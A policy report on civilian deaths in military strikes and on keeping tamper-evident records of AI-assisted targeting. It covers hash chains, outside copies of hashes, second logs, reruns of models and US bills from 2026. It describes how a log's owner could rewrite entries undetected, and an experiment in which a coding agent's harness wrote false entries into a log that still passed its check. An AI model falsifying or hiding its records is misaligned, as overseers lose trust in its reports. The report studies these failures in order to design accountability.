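According to the findings, soldiers had seen a gunman on one of the aid trucks that the cars were escorting. After the trucks unloaded at a warehouse, the cars left, and a commander wrongly assumed that they were carrying gunmen. The charity had coordinated the journey with the army, but the people directing the strike did not recognise the cars as the charity's. The army called the attack a grave mistake that broke its procedures. It dismissed a major and a reserve colonel, and reprimanded three more senior commanders.

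The army could answer quickly for several reasons. It knew almost at once that it had carried out the strike and who the victims were, so it could skip the screening that ended most of the American cases. It had drone video, and the officers it needed to question were available. It also had a standing body for such inquiries, the Fact-Finding Assessment Mechanism, whose members come from outside the chain of command under review. Political pressure was unusually strong because six of the dead were foreigners, including citizens of Britain, Australia, Poland and the United States, and their governments demanded an explanation.

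The Israeli army took four days to establish the main errors and dismiss two people, but it did not determine in that time whether anyone had committed a crime. World Central Kitchen asked for an independent investigation because it did not believe the army could credibly examine its own failure. The Australian government sent Mark Binskin, a former head of Australia's armed forces, to review the army's inquiry, and he found it timely and largely sufficient. When Binskin reported in August 2024, Israel's military prosecutors had still not decided whether to open a criminal case.

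Other Israeli inquiries have been slower or produced no public result. In March 2025 soldiers killed 15 medics and rescue workers near Rafah. The army first claimed their vehicles had approached without headlights or emergency signals, but a video from a dead medic's phone showed the lights on. The inquiry took about four weeks and found professional failures. The army dismissed a deputy battalion commander, partly for giving an incomplete and inaccurate report.

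Action on Armed Violence, a British research group, counted 52 cases between October 2023 and June 2025 in which the Israeli military said it had investigated, or would investigate, alleged harm or wrongdoing by its forces. Seven ended without a finding of fault, and 39 were still open or had no reported outcome. One led to a prison sentence for abusing detainees. The group relied on English-language news reports, so it may have missed some outcomes. The military says it examines exceptional incidents and its prosecutors then decide whether to open a criminal investigation.

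The World Central Kitchen case is a poor guide to how quickly Israel usually reports. But it shows that a military can identify its main mistakes within days when it has video of the strike and access to the officers involved, knows who died, and wants an answer. The Pentagon had much of this after Minab, but it still has not published its report.

### The US civilian harm programme and its cuts

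In January 2022, after the Kabul drone strike and the Times's investigation, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered an overhaul. The resulting plan, published that August, contained 133 actions for the Pentagon to finish by September 2025. They included creating a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to train staff and study past cases, placing specialists in the regional commands, and setting up a shared database for reports of civilian harm. ProPublica reported that about 200 people were assigned to the programme.

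The specialists were meant to map where civilians lived before an attack, update the no-strike list and, after a strike, help find out what had gone wrong and pass on the lessons. According to notes by Wes Bryant, a former adviser at the centre, Admiral Bradley, who later ordered the second boat strike, had staff at the Joint Special Operations Command review strikes that had killed civilians, and he used the results to change procedures.

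The programme was already behind schedule when it was cut. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. Hiring was slow, and the steering committee did not decide which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024. The Pentagon had also rejected a recommendation from Congress's auditors to set goals for measuring the programme's effect. Former officials told ProPublica that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths, but there are no figures to test this.

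In February 2025 Army and Pentagon officials proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the centre. By April 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth had announced no decision, but much of the programme had stopped. The Army ended funding for the database, due to enter use in October 2025. The steering committee no longer met, and many specialists left or moved to other jobs. Centcom's ten-person team shrank to one, although ProPublica reported that "a handful" of posts were refilled for the Iran war. Turse reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) that the Pentagon developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

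Supporters of the cuts argue that the laws of war and the targeting process already protect civilians, and that extra oversight could make commanders hesitate. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress in May 2026 that the Pentagon was still committed to reducing civilian harm and suggested that reorganisation had caused some of the disruption, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). The Pentagon's policy chief told the inspector general that the centre still had full-time staff, as the law requires, and that policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities. A defence official claimed that Maven offers a "better layer of protection", according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*.

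The duplication argument has some merit before a strike, because targeting staff and lawyers are already supposed to check for civilians. It is weaker after a strike, because neither a targeting lawyer nor Maven's target list replaces the people who collect witness accounts and compare them with strike records. The inspector general rejected the policy chief's legal argument because the law requires the centre to perform particular tasks, not just to exist. Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told Driscoll that the Army was breaking the law.

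Hegseth's department polled the commanders, and all of them opposed cutting the civilian protection programme, ProPublica reporter Megan Rose told NPR in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026). By August 2026, about two dozen of the programme's more than 150 specialists remained. The Pentagon was considering increasing the number to about 70, but Hegseth had not approved it. Bowman's sources said the Iran war had produced scores of incidents that deserved at least an initial review, many of them apparently caused by Israeli strikes.

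### Why reviews cannot give an error rate

Even a well-staffed review system that examined only reported strikes would not show how often strikes go wrong. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes and 50 of them kill civilians. Relatives and journalists report 20 of the 50, along with 20 strikes that harmed nobody. A perfect review would confirm only the 20 correct reports, so the force would acknowledge civilian deaths in 2 per cent of its strikes. Reviewers could not learn from the 40 reports that the true figure is 5 per cent.

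In its 1,311 assessments, the military judged about one in six reports credible. The share of strikes that killed civilians could be higher or lower, because whether a strike produces a report depends on who survived, whether they had a telephone and whether a monitoring group was watching. Khan found villages in rural southern Afghanistan where airstrikes had killed many civilians and no one had ever spoken to a journalist.

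A better estimate has to start from the strikes themselves. In a 2017 investigation of nearly 150 coalition airstrikes in Iraq for The New York Times Magazine, Khan and Anand Gopal found that one in five had killed civilians. The Intercept notes that this was more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged, which works out to roughly one strike in 155. The reporters worked in areas they could reach after Islamic State had left, so their figure may not hold for the whole war, but such a large gap is hard to explain by the choice of places alone.

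A count of civilian deaths does not measure how many strikes hit the wrong target. A missile that hits the wrong building when it is empty kills nobody and may never lead to a complaint, while a strike on the right building can kill a passer-by.

The military's definitions can hide mistakes as well. The Department of War assessed that US strikes in 2025 killed 153 civilians, all in three attacks in Yemen. It reported none in Latin America and the Caribbean, despite the boat strikes. Its count excludes people it considers to have lost civilian protection by taking part in hostilities, which could leave out a fisherman killed by mistake.

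A force also needs a complete list of its strikes to sample them at random. In the war against Islamic State, staff sometimes typed strikes into the log by hand, and Khan found that the coalition often knew its logs were flawed.

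## What a record of an AI-assisted strike must contain

Early on 3 February 2024, a US missile destroyed a parked car in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border. It killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. US forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria that night with more than 125 precision munitions, according to a Centcom statement reproduced by Airwars. They were retaliating for a drone attack in Jordan that killed three American soldiers.

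Later that month Schuyler Moore, then Centcom's chief technology officer, said that machine-learning algorithms had helped narrow down the night's targets. According to Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*, Moore said Project Maven's software found possible targets but did not verify them, and that a person checked every step involving AI.

In December 2024 the US-led coalition accepted that it had probably killed two civilians that day, but did not say whether they died in Iraq or Syria. A US general then signed a two-line condolence letter to al-Rawi's family, which did not explain how he had died.

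In 2026 Airwars and The Independent asked the military whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson first replied that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". Airwars reported that the spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 Moore had described. The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) reported that the military also said it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or the collateral damage estimate.

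Both answers can be true if the investigators' file would not have mentioned AI in any case. But then the lack of any "indication" is almost worthless as evidence. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and found that they do not examine the technology used to choose the target.

Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that the second answer implies the military is not keeping a record of its targeting assessments. That may be right, but the records could also exist in Maven without being linked to this strike. The strike may also not have been on Moore's list. An unnamed US official said that aircraft had attacked a few targets that appeared only after the mission had begun.

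If Al-Rawi was a bystander at a correctly identified target, investigators would want to know whether any person or software had looked for people near the car. If the software had picked out the car by mistake, they would need to check what else the same model had labelled. Two years after the strike, the military could not say which of these inquiries to pursue.

### What armed forces keep now

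Armed forces already record a great deal about their strikes, and investigators have used most of it.

| Record | What it shows | What it cannot show by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Video from aircraft | The scene before and after the attack | Who was watching, and why the place became a target |
| Chat and radio | What people told each other, and when | What the software displayed, and doubts that nobody expressed |
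| Target folder | The intelligence, the plan and any legal restrictions | Which parts a reviewer read |
| Collateral damage estimate | The expected harm to civilians | Whether staff had identified the target correctly |
| Strike log | The time, place and weapon | Whether software had proposed the target |

Informal records can be the most revealing. The US military justified its 2019 strike at Baghuz as self-defence. Analysts watching the video noted in their chat log women, children and a man with a gun. They did not mention active combat, according to two people who had viewed the log, in a New York Times account quoted by Airwars.

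These records do not connect the strike to the software. In 2024 Centcom's version of the Maven Smart System drew on 179 data sources, according to CSIS. Its image-recognition and language models came from different suppliers. Maven may log much of what passes between these sources and models, but an investigator who starts from a student's death in al-Qaim needs a way to find the entries for that strike.

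The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which made the image models, has introduced a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. The label would help only if it stayed attached when an analyst copied the product into a target folder and when someone else condensed the folder into a summary.

Companies have the same difficulty. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank must find out which version of the model was running, how staff had configured it and who approved its release. These details are often scattered across configuration files, development tools and emails.

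### What a usable record contains

Every strike needs a single identifier that each system attaches to its entries about that strike. With such an identifier, an investigator could have searched for the al-Qaim strike and seen whether Maven had contributed to it.

For each source, the record should give the dates of the observation and the latest edit. Correcting a spelling mistake in an old database entry makes the entry look recent, even though nobody has looked at the building again. The record should also show where each source got its information, so that reviewers can tell when several sources copied the same entry.

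The record must include the version and settings of each piece of software, and any instructions that a user typed into it. If a model turns out to mistake school buses for military trucks, the force can then find every target that version labelled.

The record must also preserve the output as it appeared on the screen, with its confidence score and an explanation of what the score measures. A score of 91 per cent may refer only to whether an image shows a large building, and not to what is inside. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) points out that decision-support systems often have several layers, and that users need to understand each layer as well as the combination. For example, the record should keep the image model's label separate from the priority that another program gave the target. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus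 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers of AI agents also log rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced a decision.

Warnings need their own entries, with the time they appeared, who dismissed them and why. Optional checks that nobody requested also need entries. According to military experts in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), reviewers normally look over planned targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they notice an anomaly, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. The experts did not know whether anyone had asked for this at Minab. The record should require an answer for every target, because an investigator can't tell from a blank whether nobody requested the comparison or somebody forgot to fill in the form.

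The system should log which files the reviewer opened and for how long. The approver should record their reasons and any doubts. Anyone who later finds a mistake should add a correction and leave the original entry in place, because an investigator needs to know what people believed at the time.

An approval must also specify what the person approved. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm that claims a person approves every email its AI agent sends to outsiders. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded that a user had clicked to confirm. But the firm's policy required a person to approve the recipient and the attachment in advance through a separate server, which had no such approval. The click therefore did not show that the firm had followed its policy.

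The record of a strike must include the coordinates, the weapon and the version of the target folder that the approver saw. A system could then automatically compare the approved coordinates with the aircraft's aimpoint, which could have exposed the mistake at Kunduz before the first shot.

Zhao also recommends deciding in advance what evidence would settle a claim. For example, a single strike without an approval disproves the claim that a person approved every strike in March, provided the approval log is complete. To support the claim, an auditor needs a complete list of strikes and a valid approval for each. If a necessary record has disappeared, the claim cannot be settled, and the auditor should name the missing record and treat its loss as a separate failure. By this standard, the military's statement that it had "no way of knowing" about al-Qaim was a finding about its record-keeping.

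*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) observes that rules on traceable decisions generally require a record of times, context and who was involved, as well as protection against tampering, but do not supply a complete data format. An armed force would therefore have to write its own format.

### A worked record for an outdated target

The invented record below covers a US strike on the warehouse from the earlier example, which the database still lists as a missile store although it became a clinic three years ago. The record shows what an investigator would find after the strike and which entries could have exposed the mistake beforehand.

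| Entry | Contents | Could it expose the error before the strike? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Database | "Missile store". Last edit 8 months ago; last check of the building's use 7 years ago | Yes |
| 2. Images | Newest image in the folder is 6 years old. The archive holds one from 9 days ago, which nobody opened | Yes |
| 3. Analyst's remark | Two years ago: "New public entrance and ambulance bay. Check use." No reply | Yes |
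| 4. Software | Image model 7.1: "large building", confidence 0.91. Ranking program 4.2: priority 212 of 900, using the description in entry 1 | Yes, because the score does not concern the building's use |
| 5. Warning | "Use last checked more than 5 years ago." The reviewer dismissed it after 3 seconds, giving the reason "deadline" | Yes |
| 6. Reviewer's activity | Summary open for 38 seconds; images and remark never opened | Yes, because it shows that the reviewer did not check the building's use |
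| 7. No-strike list | No match. The list takes descriptions from the same database | No |
| 8. Collateral damage estimate | No civilian deaths expected, assuming an unoccupied store | No |
| 9. Approver | Approved these coordinates in a batch of 40. Reason: "valid military target" | No |
| 10. Correction after the strike | The building was a clinic. Fourteen other targets were last checked in the same week as this one | Too late for this target, but not for the other fourteen |

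Entries 7 to 9 all depend on the old description in entry 1, although they look like three more confirmations. An investigator who had only these entries might conclude that staff had followed the procedure and found nothing wrong.

Entries 3 and 5 could both expose the error, but the remark in entry 3 gives a much better reason to look again. Few missile stores have an ambulance bay, while hundreds of the 900 targets may carry the same warning as entry 5. Opening the recent image would take a minute or two.

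The record also helps separate the software's contribution from its users' contribution. Here, as at Minab, the wrong description came from the database, so retraining the image model would not fix the error.

The record can't protect the clinic if nobody reads it until after the strike. The force could program its system to hold any strike on a target that has an unanswered remark or a newer image that nobody has opened. This would delay some lawful strikes. An urgent attack might need an exception, and the record should then explain it.

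### How a hash chain reveals later changes

After the strike, the reviewer might want to change "deadline" in entry 5 to "confirmed by telephone". A tamper-evident log can reveal that edit, although it cannot prevent it.

The log uses a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short code of fixed length. The same data always produces the same code, and changing one letter changes the code. With a good hash function, it is practically impossible to find other data that gives the same code.

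If H is the hash function, the code for entry number i is

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry(i))

Each code therefore depends on its own entry and the previous code, and through that code on all earlier entries. The first entry uses an agreed starting value, h(0).

In a simplified version, the entries are the numbers 5, 8 and 2. Starting from h(0) = 0, each code comes from multiplying the previous code by 7, adding the entry and keeping the last two digits. The codes are 5, 43 and 3. If the second entry is later changed from 8 to 9, the codes become 5, 44 and 10. The third code changes even though the third entry is the same. A real hash function does the same with text, images or video, and its codes are far too long and irregular to forge by trial and error.

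In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what AI agents may do, each log row contains a sequence number, the previous row's hash and its own hash. A checking program recalculates this chain of hashes from the start and reports the first break. It can distinguish a missing row from an altered one.

Someone who controls the entire log can still change entry 5 and recalculate every later hash, producing a chain that looks intact. To prevent this, an outside party has to hold copies of the latest hash. If an inspector general receives the hash at noon and someone rewrites a morning entry that afternoon, the recalculated chain will not match the inspector's copy. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) says that a log kept within one organisation does not "remove the operator from the trust model".

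The outside party does not need to see any intelligence, because nobody can work backwards from a hash to the data. A short entry such as "approved" needs a random value added before hashing, or an outsider could guess it by hashing likely words. The force should also send hashes at fixed times, since a sudden increase could reveal that an attack is coming.

The more often the outside party receives a hash, the more of the log is protected. If it gets one every hour, somebody can still rewrite or delete anything added since the last hash. Sending one just before the attack is therefore important, because it stops anyone from later writing a better reason for the approval and passing it off as one given beforehand.

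The methods are well established. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces hash chains to work on digital time-stamping by Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta. Certificate Transparency, a public system for checking the certificates that identify websites, uses a related method across the internet. It arranges hashes in a tree instead of a single line, so an auditor can confirm that one entry belongs to a log of a million by checking about 20 hashes. If a military log used the same structure, an auditor could verify the entries on one strike without seeing the others.

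In *Verification Is Possible*, the physicist Jürgen Altmann (2024) proposes outside checks on attacks by remotely operated weapons. The control station would record what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands and the names of those responsible. The weapon would keep a second record. The state would hold both records, but an international organisation would collect their hashes. Months later, the organisation could choose attacks at random or on suspicion, ask for the original data and check it against the hashes.

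Altmann designed the scheme to show that a person, not a computer, had controlled the attack. Its record starts just before the operator selects a target, so it would miss a database error made years earlier. Altmann acknowledges that the scheme needs testing, and states would have to agree to it. But it shows that outside verification does not require a force to publish secrets during a war.

### False entries and events nobody logged

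A hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added a hash chain to the log of an AI coding agent and made the software record false information. In 14 runs, the software left out a reply from the AI model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

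Logs can be incomplete without anyone cheating. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding program, failed to record some of the model's actions in 19 of 28 ordinary runs. The program rejected some of the model's replies and saved neither the replies nor the rejections, so the logs looked orderly despite the gaps.

Careful reading is not enough to detect altered records. When researchers altered 115 records in one place each, groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, noticed 37 per cent of the alterations and wrongly suspected 10 per cent of the unaltered records.

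A second log worked much better. The researchers independently recorded what passed between the model and the software that ran it, then compared the two logs. In one test, this detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. These were coding tasks on a researcher's computer, so the rates may not hold in a headquarters with dozens of connected systems. A second log should still help there, because anyone who wanted to hide an event would have to falsify two records kept by different people.

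Armed forces have several possible second records. The image archive can log each time someone opens a picture, independently of the targeting program. Aircraft can log weapon releases, and the staff who load missiles can count how many come back. If four missiles are gone and the strike log accounts for three, an auditor knows something is missing. But the people who keep these records may all answer to the same commander, so an outside body should also receive the hashes of the second records.

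An Air Force colonel named Korsak told the Senate Armed Services Committee that a unit in the war against Islamic State had intentionally entered false information in its strike log to cover up incidents, according to *How the U.S. Hid an Airstrike That Killed Dozens of Civilians*, a New York Times article reproduced on RallyPoint. The Pentagon's later review of the Baghuz strike rejected the claim of a cover-up there. If Korsak was right about the log, a hash chain would have preserved the false entries unchanged, but comparing them with the aircraft's own data might have exposed them.

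### Models that cannot repeat an answer

An investigator may want to run the software again to see whether it still recommends the same target. This often works with simple image-recognition software, if the force has kept the model and the image. A large language model usually generates its words partly at random, so the same question can produce a different answer. Small differences between computers can also change the result.

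*AUDITA* (2026) draws on earlier systems that recorded their inputs and random choices. A log can store the seed, a number that determines those choices, and a hash that identifies the exact model. These records help reviewers reproduce the model's output only while the force can still run the model. The Pentagon may lose access to a model for commercial or political reasons. In 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models within six months, including one that was part of Maven.

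The data also changes. If Maven draws on 179 sources, many of them live, a later run will use different information unless the force saved what the program received. Saving everything would take an enormous amount of storage, so a more practical rule is to save the exact inputs and output for every target proposed for attack, and only samples of the rest.

Even an imperfect rerun can be informative. If a model recommends the clinic as a target in 95 of 100 reruns, the original recommendation was probably not due to chance. Investigators could then remove the words "missile store" from the input and rerun the model. If the recommendation disappears, the old description probably produced it.

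### Explanations written by the machine

A language model asked why it recommended a target will usually produce a plausible reason, but it generates that reason in the same way as any other text. The explanation may cite recent vehicle movements when the recommendation actually depended on the database description. The record should include the explanation, since the reviewer may have relied on it, but label it as model output and not as evidence of how the model worked.

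People and AI systems can easily confuse an agent's own statements with independently supported evidence. Dai and colleagues asked AI models to examine agents' records and identify which evidence had support beyond the agent's own words. The models overestimated the share of evidence with such support by 18 to 55 percentage points. An investigator who uses AI to search thousands of strike records could repeat this mistake across many of them.

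For similar reasons, Ojewale and colleagues put more weight on recording the process around a model, including its version, its data and who approved its use. That information cannot explain every recommendation, but others can check it.

### Deletion, secrecy and loss

In June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed a target in Hawija, Iraq, and killed at least 70 civilians. A form asked about suspected civilian harm, and the Dutch commander ticked "no" because there was no "hard evidence". As a result, other reviews did not start, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025).

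The Dutch military later claimed that someone had overwritten the video of the aftermath the next day because it showed nothing important. When a commission of inquiry asked for the footage, officials said it no longer existed, NL Times reported. In March 2025, weeks after the commission published its findings, the ministry announced that the video had been found at a military base. The footage showed the industrial area around the target "completely wiped out".

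With an outside list of the files and their hashes, the commission would have known that the video had existed and which file to look for, but the list could not have stopped anyone from deleting the video. To prevent deletion, a force needs a fixed retention period that applies whether or not anyone thinks the footage matters. It should keep a target's history for at least as long as the target stays on a list, and for years after a strike, because evidence of civilian deaths often arrives late.

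Keeping every record forever also has a drawback, because the files include surveillance of people who did nothing wrong. The aiAuthZ system can erase the contents of old entries while keeping their hashes and the recorded decisions. The hash chain remains intact, but nobody can review the erased material, so erasure suits routine footage better than video of a strike.

Secrecy can also limit what outsiders are able to check. The Dutch defence minister agreed to show one Hawija video at a briefing after staff had removed operational details. The minister withheld another because it revealed too much about how F-16s operate, according to a letter published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025). Partner countries still fly the aircraft, so even ten-year-old footage may be sensitive. A shortened or blurred video also has a different hash from the original, so outsiders cannot check it directly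 against the original's hash. If the force had hashed each minute separately, outsiders could verify the minutes it released even if it withheld others, though the government could still refuse to release any.

Records can also be lost by accident in battle. A missile destroys its own memory when it hits, and jamming can cut the link to a drone. For weapons that destroy themselves, Altmann suggests sending the information to the control station before the attack. Aircraft that lose contact can store entries and transmit them later, along with the time the connection failed. Auditors should report the gaps that remain without assuming that they hide a mistake, but should look more closely at a unit whose records often vanish after disputed strikes.

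### Reviewers who click to satisfy the log

People change their behaviour when a system records it. If a form requires a reason for every approval, a hurried reviewer may paste "valid military target" every time. Zhao notes that a confirmation does not show what the person understood.

Zhao warns that separate approval for every action can encourage automation bias, and prefers one approval for a clearly defined group of actions. That is reasonable for emails to a single recipient but riskier for strikes on 40 buildings, because each building may have a different history and one may be a clinic.

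A record is more useful if it captures work the reviewer has to do anyway, such as retrieving an image, and answers to questions that require looking at the image. "What is next to the north entrance?" is harder to answer without looking than "Have you checked the image?" Auditors can compare a sample of the answers with the images, though reviewers may still copy one another's answers or let another program write them.

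Keeping a record can also discourage honesty. The analysts' chat about Baghuz is valuable because they wrote down what they saw as they watched. If analysts expect every remark to become evidence against them, they may phone instead of writing. A force can reduce this risk by promising not to punish people for recording doubts that prove wrong, and by investigating why nobody answered a doubt that was justified.

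## Whether logging rules bind armed forces

The tools for keeping a good record of a strike already exist, but few rules require armed forces to use them. The main US directive on autonomy covers weapons and leaves out much of the software that only proposes targets. In November 2026, Congress was still negotiating over bills that would require records of how AI contributed to a strike. Most other rules are policies that defence ministries set for themselves, and the main international commitments on military AI are voluntary or unwritten.

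### Directive 3000.09 and its waivers

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012. The current version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023), requires testing and a way for people to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. Weapons must also allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to control the weapon by hand. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold explain in *The NDAA* (2026) that a commander can assess the surroundings, decide to deploy a weapon and then let it operate by itself.

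Under the Pentagon's directive, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops use it. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review if there is an "urgent military need". The directive contains no penalty of its own. Officials can refuse to approve a weapon, but nobody outside the Pentagon takes part in the decision.

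Congress has added some duties that the Pentagon cannot drop by rewriting the directive. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, requires the defence secretary to tell the defence committees about each waiver. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the notice is due within 30 days and must give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration in unclassified form. An earlier act requires annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. Congress learns through these laws which weapons skipped the review, but they do not require a record of what happened in any particular strike.

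The public learns less. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the reviews, a Pentagon spokesperson would not comment on any particular weapon.

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) ordered on 5 June 2026 an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The order has two stated aims, neither of which mentions records: to account for rapid advances in AI and to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the memorandum also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and called for a new policy on governing such systems.

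### The "traceable" principle in practice

The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020, apply to all its AI, so they cover Maven as well as weapons. One of the five principles is that AI should be "traceable", meaning the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and design documents.

A system can have an auditable design without keeping a record of each strike. For example, a force could document exactly how it trained an image-recognition model but save nothing about what the model showed a reviewer on a particular night. The principle does not specify what to save after each decision, and the Pentagon judges its own compliance.

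In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported on a survey of ten Pentagon AI projects. Four were not aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and respondents for three were unsure about monitoring after deployment. Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these problems are across the department. Monitoring after deployment matters a great deal for targeting software, since some of Maven's early models lost more than half their accuracy when the military moved them from Afghanistan to the Philippines.

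US acquisition guidance also does not require a dedicated document on human oversight. A project may cover human oversight in its test plan or training manual, but an auditor cannot ask for a single file that sets out what a reviewer must check, how long the check should take and what evidence shows that the check works.

A more demanding assessment is due by January 2028. The 2026 defence act requires a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, including their documentation and compliance with ethical principles, and the department must use it to assess its major AI systems by that date. Basumallik and colleagues point out that "major" means at least 500 users a year. Maven, which every US combatant command uses, almost certainly qualifies. A program used only by a small special operations cell would not qualify, even if it helped to choose targets every day.

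The Pentagon has set more specific rules for using AI to write software. Since 8 September 2026, development teams have had to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. They must also treat AI-generated code as "unverified input", and a person must approve changes to functions critical to safety or security. A targeting rule could similarly require armed forces to treat each nomination from software as unverified and to record the software version that produced it.

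### Why a weapons rule can miss targeting software

Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by what they do after somebody activates them. It covers autonomous weapons and also semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets a person has selected. The 2023 version excludes systems that are not weapons.

Suppose engineers train an image-recognition model to find missile launchers. The directive applies if they install it in a drone that can attack what it finds. If they instead install it in a headquarters program that draws a box around the launcher, a person must still choose to attack, and the program may not count as a weapon. But the headquarters program could influence hundreds of strikes in a day, while the drone may carry out one.

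The rule was a reasonable response to the fear of machines killing without human approval, but it assumes that a person who approves a target exercises judgement. Reviewers may accept nominations without checking them, or check them against the same faulty data. Their approval then keeps the software outside the directive but does little to prevent mistakes.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours updating the existing definitions. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that extending the directive to mission planning would be a "big change". He said planning staff have many kinds of expertise and can check one another, whereas it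 is almost impossible to understand how an AI reached its decision.

Calling all such software a weapon could go too far. Weather forecasts, maps and fuel calculations also affect strikes, and a full weapons review of each would waste senior officials' time. Regulating software by its effect on decisions about force is more practical. Any program that proposes or ranks targets would have to keep records, but the most demanding reviews would still apply only to systems that can attack without a person's approval.

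### What the 2026 bills would require

Members of Congress proposed several similar rules in 2026. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced S. 4682, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, on 4 June. Four days later, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced S. 4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*.

Both chambers also put AI provisions in their versions of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the Senate committee's version, S. 4784. That version mostly follows a Democratic proposal but includes substantial parts of Kelly's bill, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The House provisions began in a subcommittee text, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National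 Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

| Bill | Records | Systems covered | Who checks | If a system falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4682 (Kelly) | Target selection data, decision logic and operator actions, sufficient for a review after the strike | Autonomous weapons and any Pentagon "artificial intelligence capability" | The Pentagon's testing director certifies weapons that can attack unsupervised | Those weapons cannot enter service; no consequence for other software |
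| S. 4697 (Schiff) | The same, including the actions of the accountable commander | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to propose, rank or attack targets | The defence secretary reports to Congress on each system | The Pentagon must stop using it |
| S. 4784 (Senate committee) | Target selection data and logic | Autonomous weapons and military AI | Senior Pentagon officials and the testing office | Officials could refuse approval under the existing review, which would become law |
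| H.R. 8800 (House subcommittee text) | "Appropriate" rules on auditability and traceability, which the Pentagon would write | Weapons, and AI that supports planning, develops targets, matches weapons to them or recommends attacks | The Pentagon, which reports to Congress twice a year | No stated penalty |

### The exceptions in the bills

Kelly's bill has the widest coverage, because its undefined term "artificial intelligence capability" is broad enough to include Maven. But its record-keeping duty applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the Pentagon would decide what is practicable. That exception is reasonable for a drone that loses its radio link, but harder to justify for headquarters software that already has user accounts and stable data storage.

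The bill requires records good enough for somebody to review a strike, but it does not require anyone to do so. Kelly also proposes an office to coordinate investigations of civilian harm. If those investigations begin only when someone reports a death, the records of most other strikes might never be read.

The bill would require staff to report to an incident repository any case in which AI selected a target contrary to the rules of engagement, even if nobody attacked the target. If a reviewer noticed that a supposed depot was a school and cancelled the strike, the mistake would enter the repository. These reports would reveal errors that never reach post-strike reviews. They would not show what share of errors reviewers catch, because unnoticed errors would go unreported.

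Schiff's bill has the strictest record-keeping clause, which omits the words "to the maximum extent practicable". But the bill exempts systems that are not weapons, and systems whose only purpose and result is to identify potential targets. Maven, the best-known targeting software, also ranks targets and lets users order strikes, so it does more than identify them. The Pentagon could still argue that Maven is exempt because it is not a weapon.

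Its rule on secure logging has a similar gap. Officials would verify the logging during a review before a weapon enters service, but semi-autonomous weapons would not need that review.

The bill's main sanction is also unclear. The Pentagon would have to "immediately cease all use" of any existing system that it could not show to be compliant. But the same section lets the plan for fixing the system include a security justification for continuing to use it in the meantime. Another section requires regular reports on non-compliant systems that remain in service. A court or committee might read the order to stop strictly, but Pentagon lawyers would have grounds to dispute that reading.

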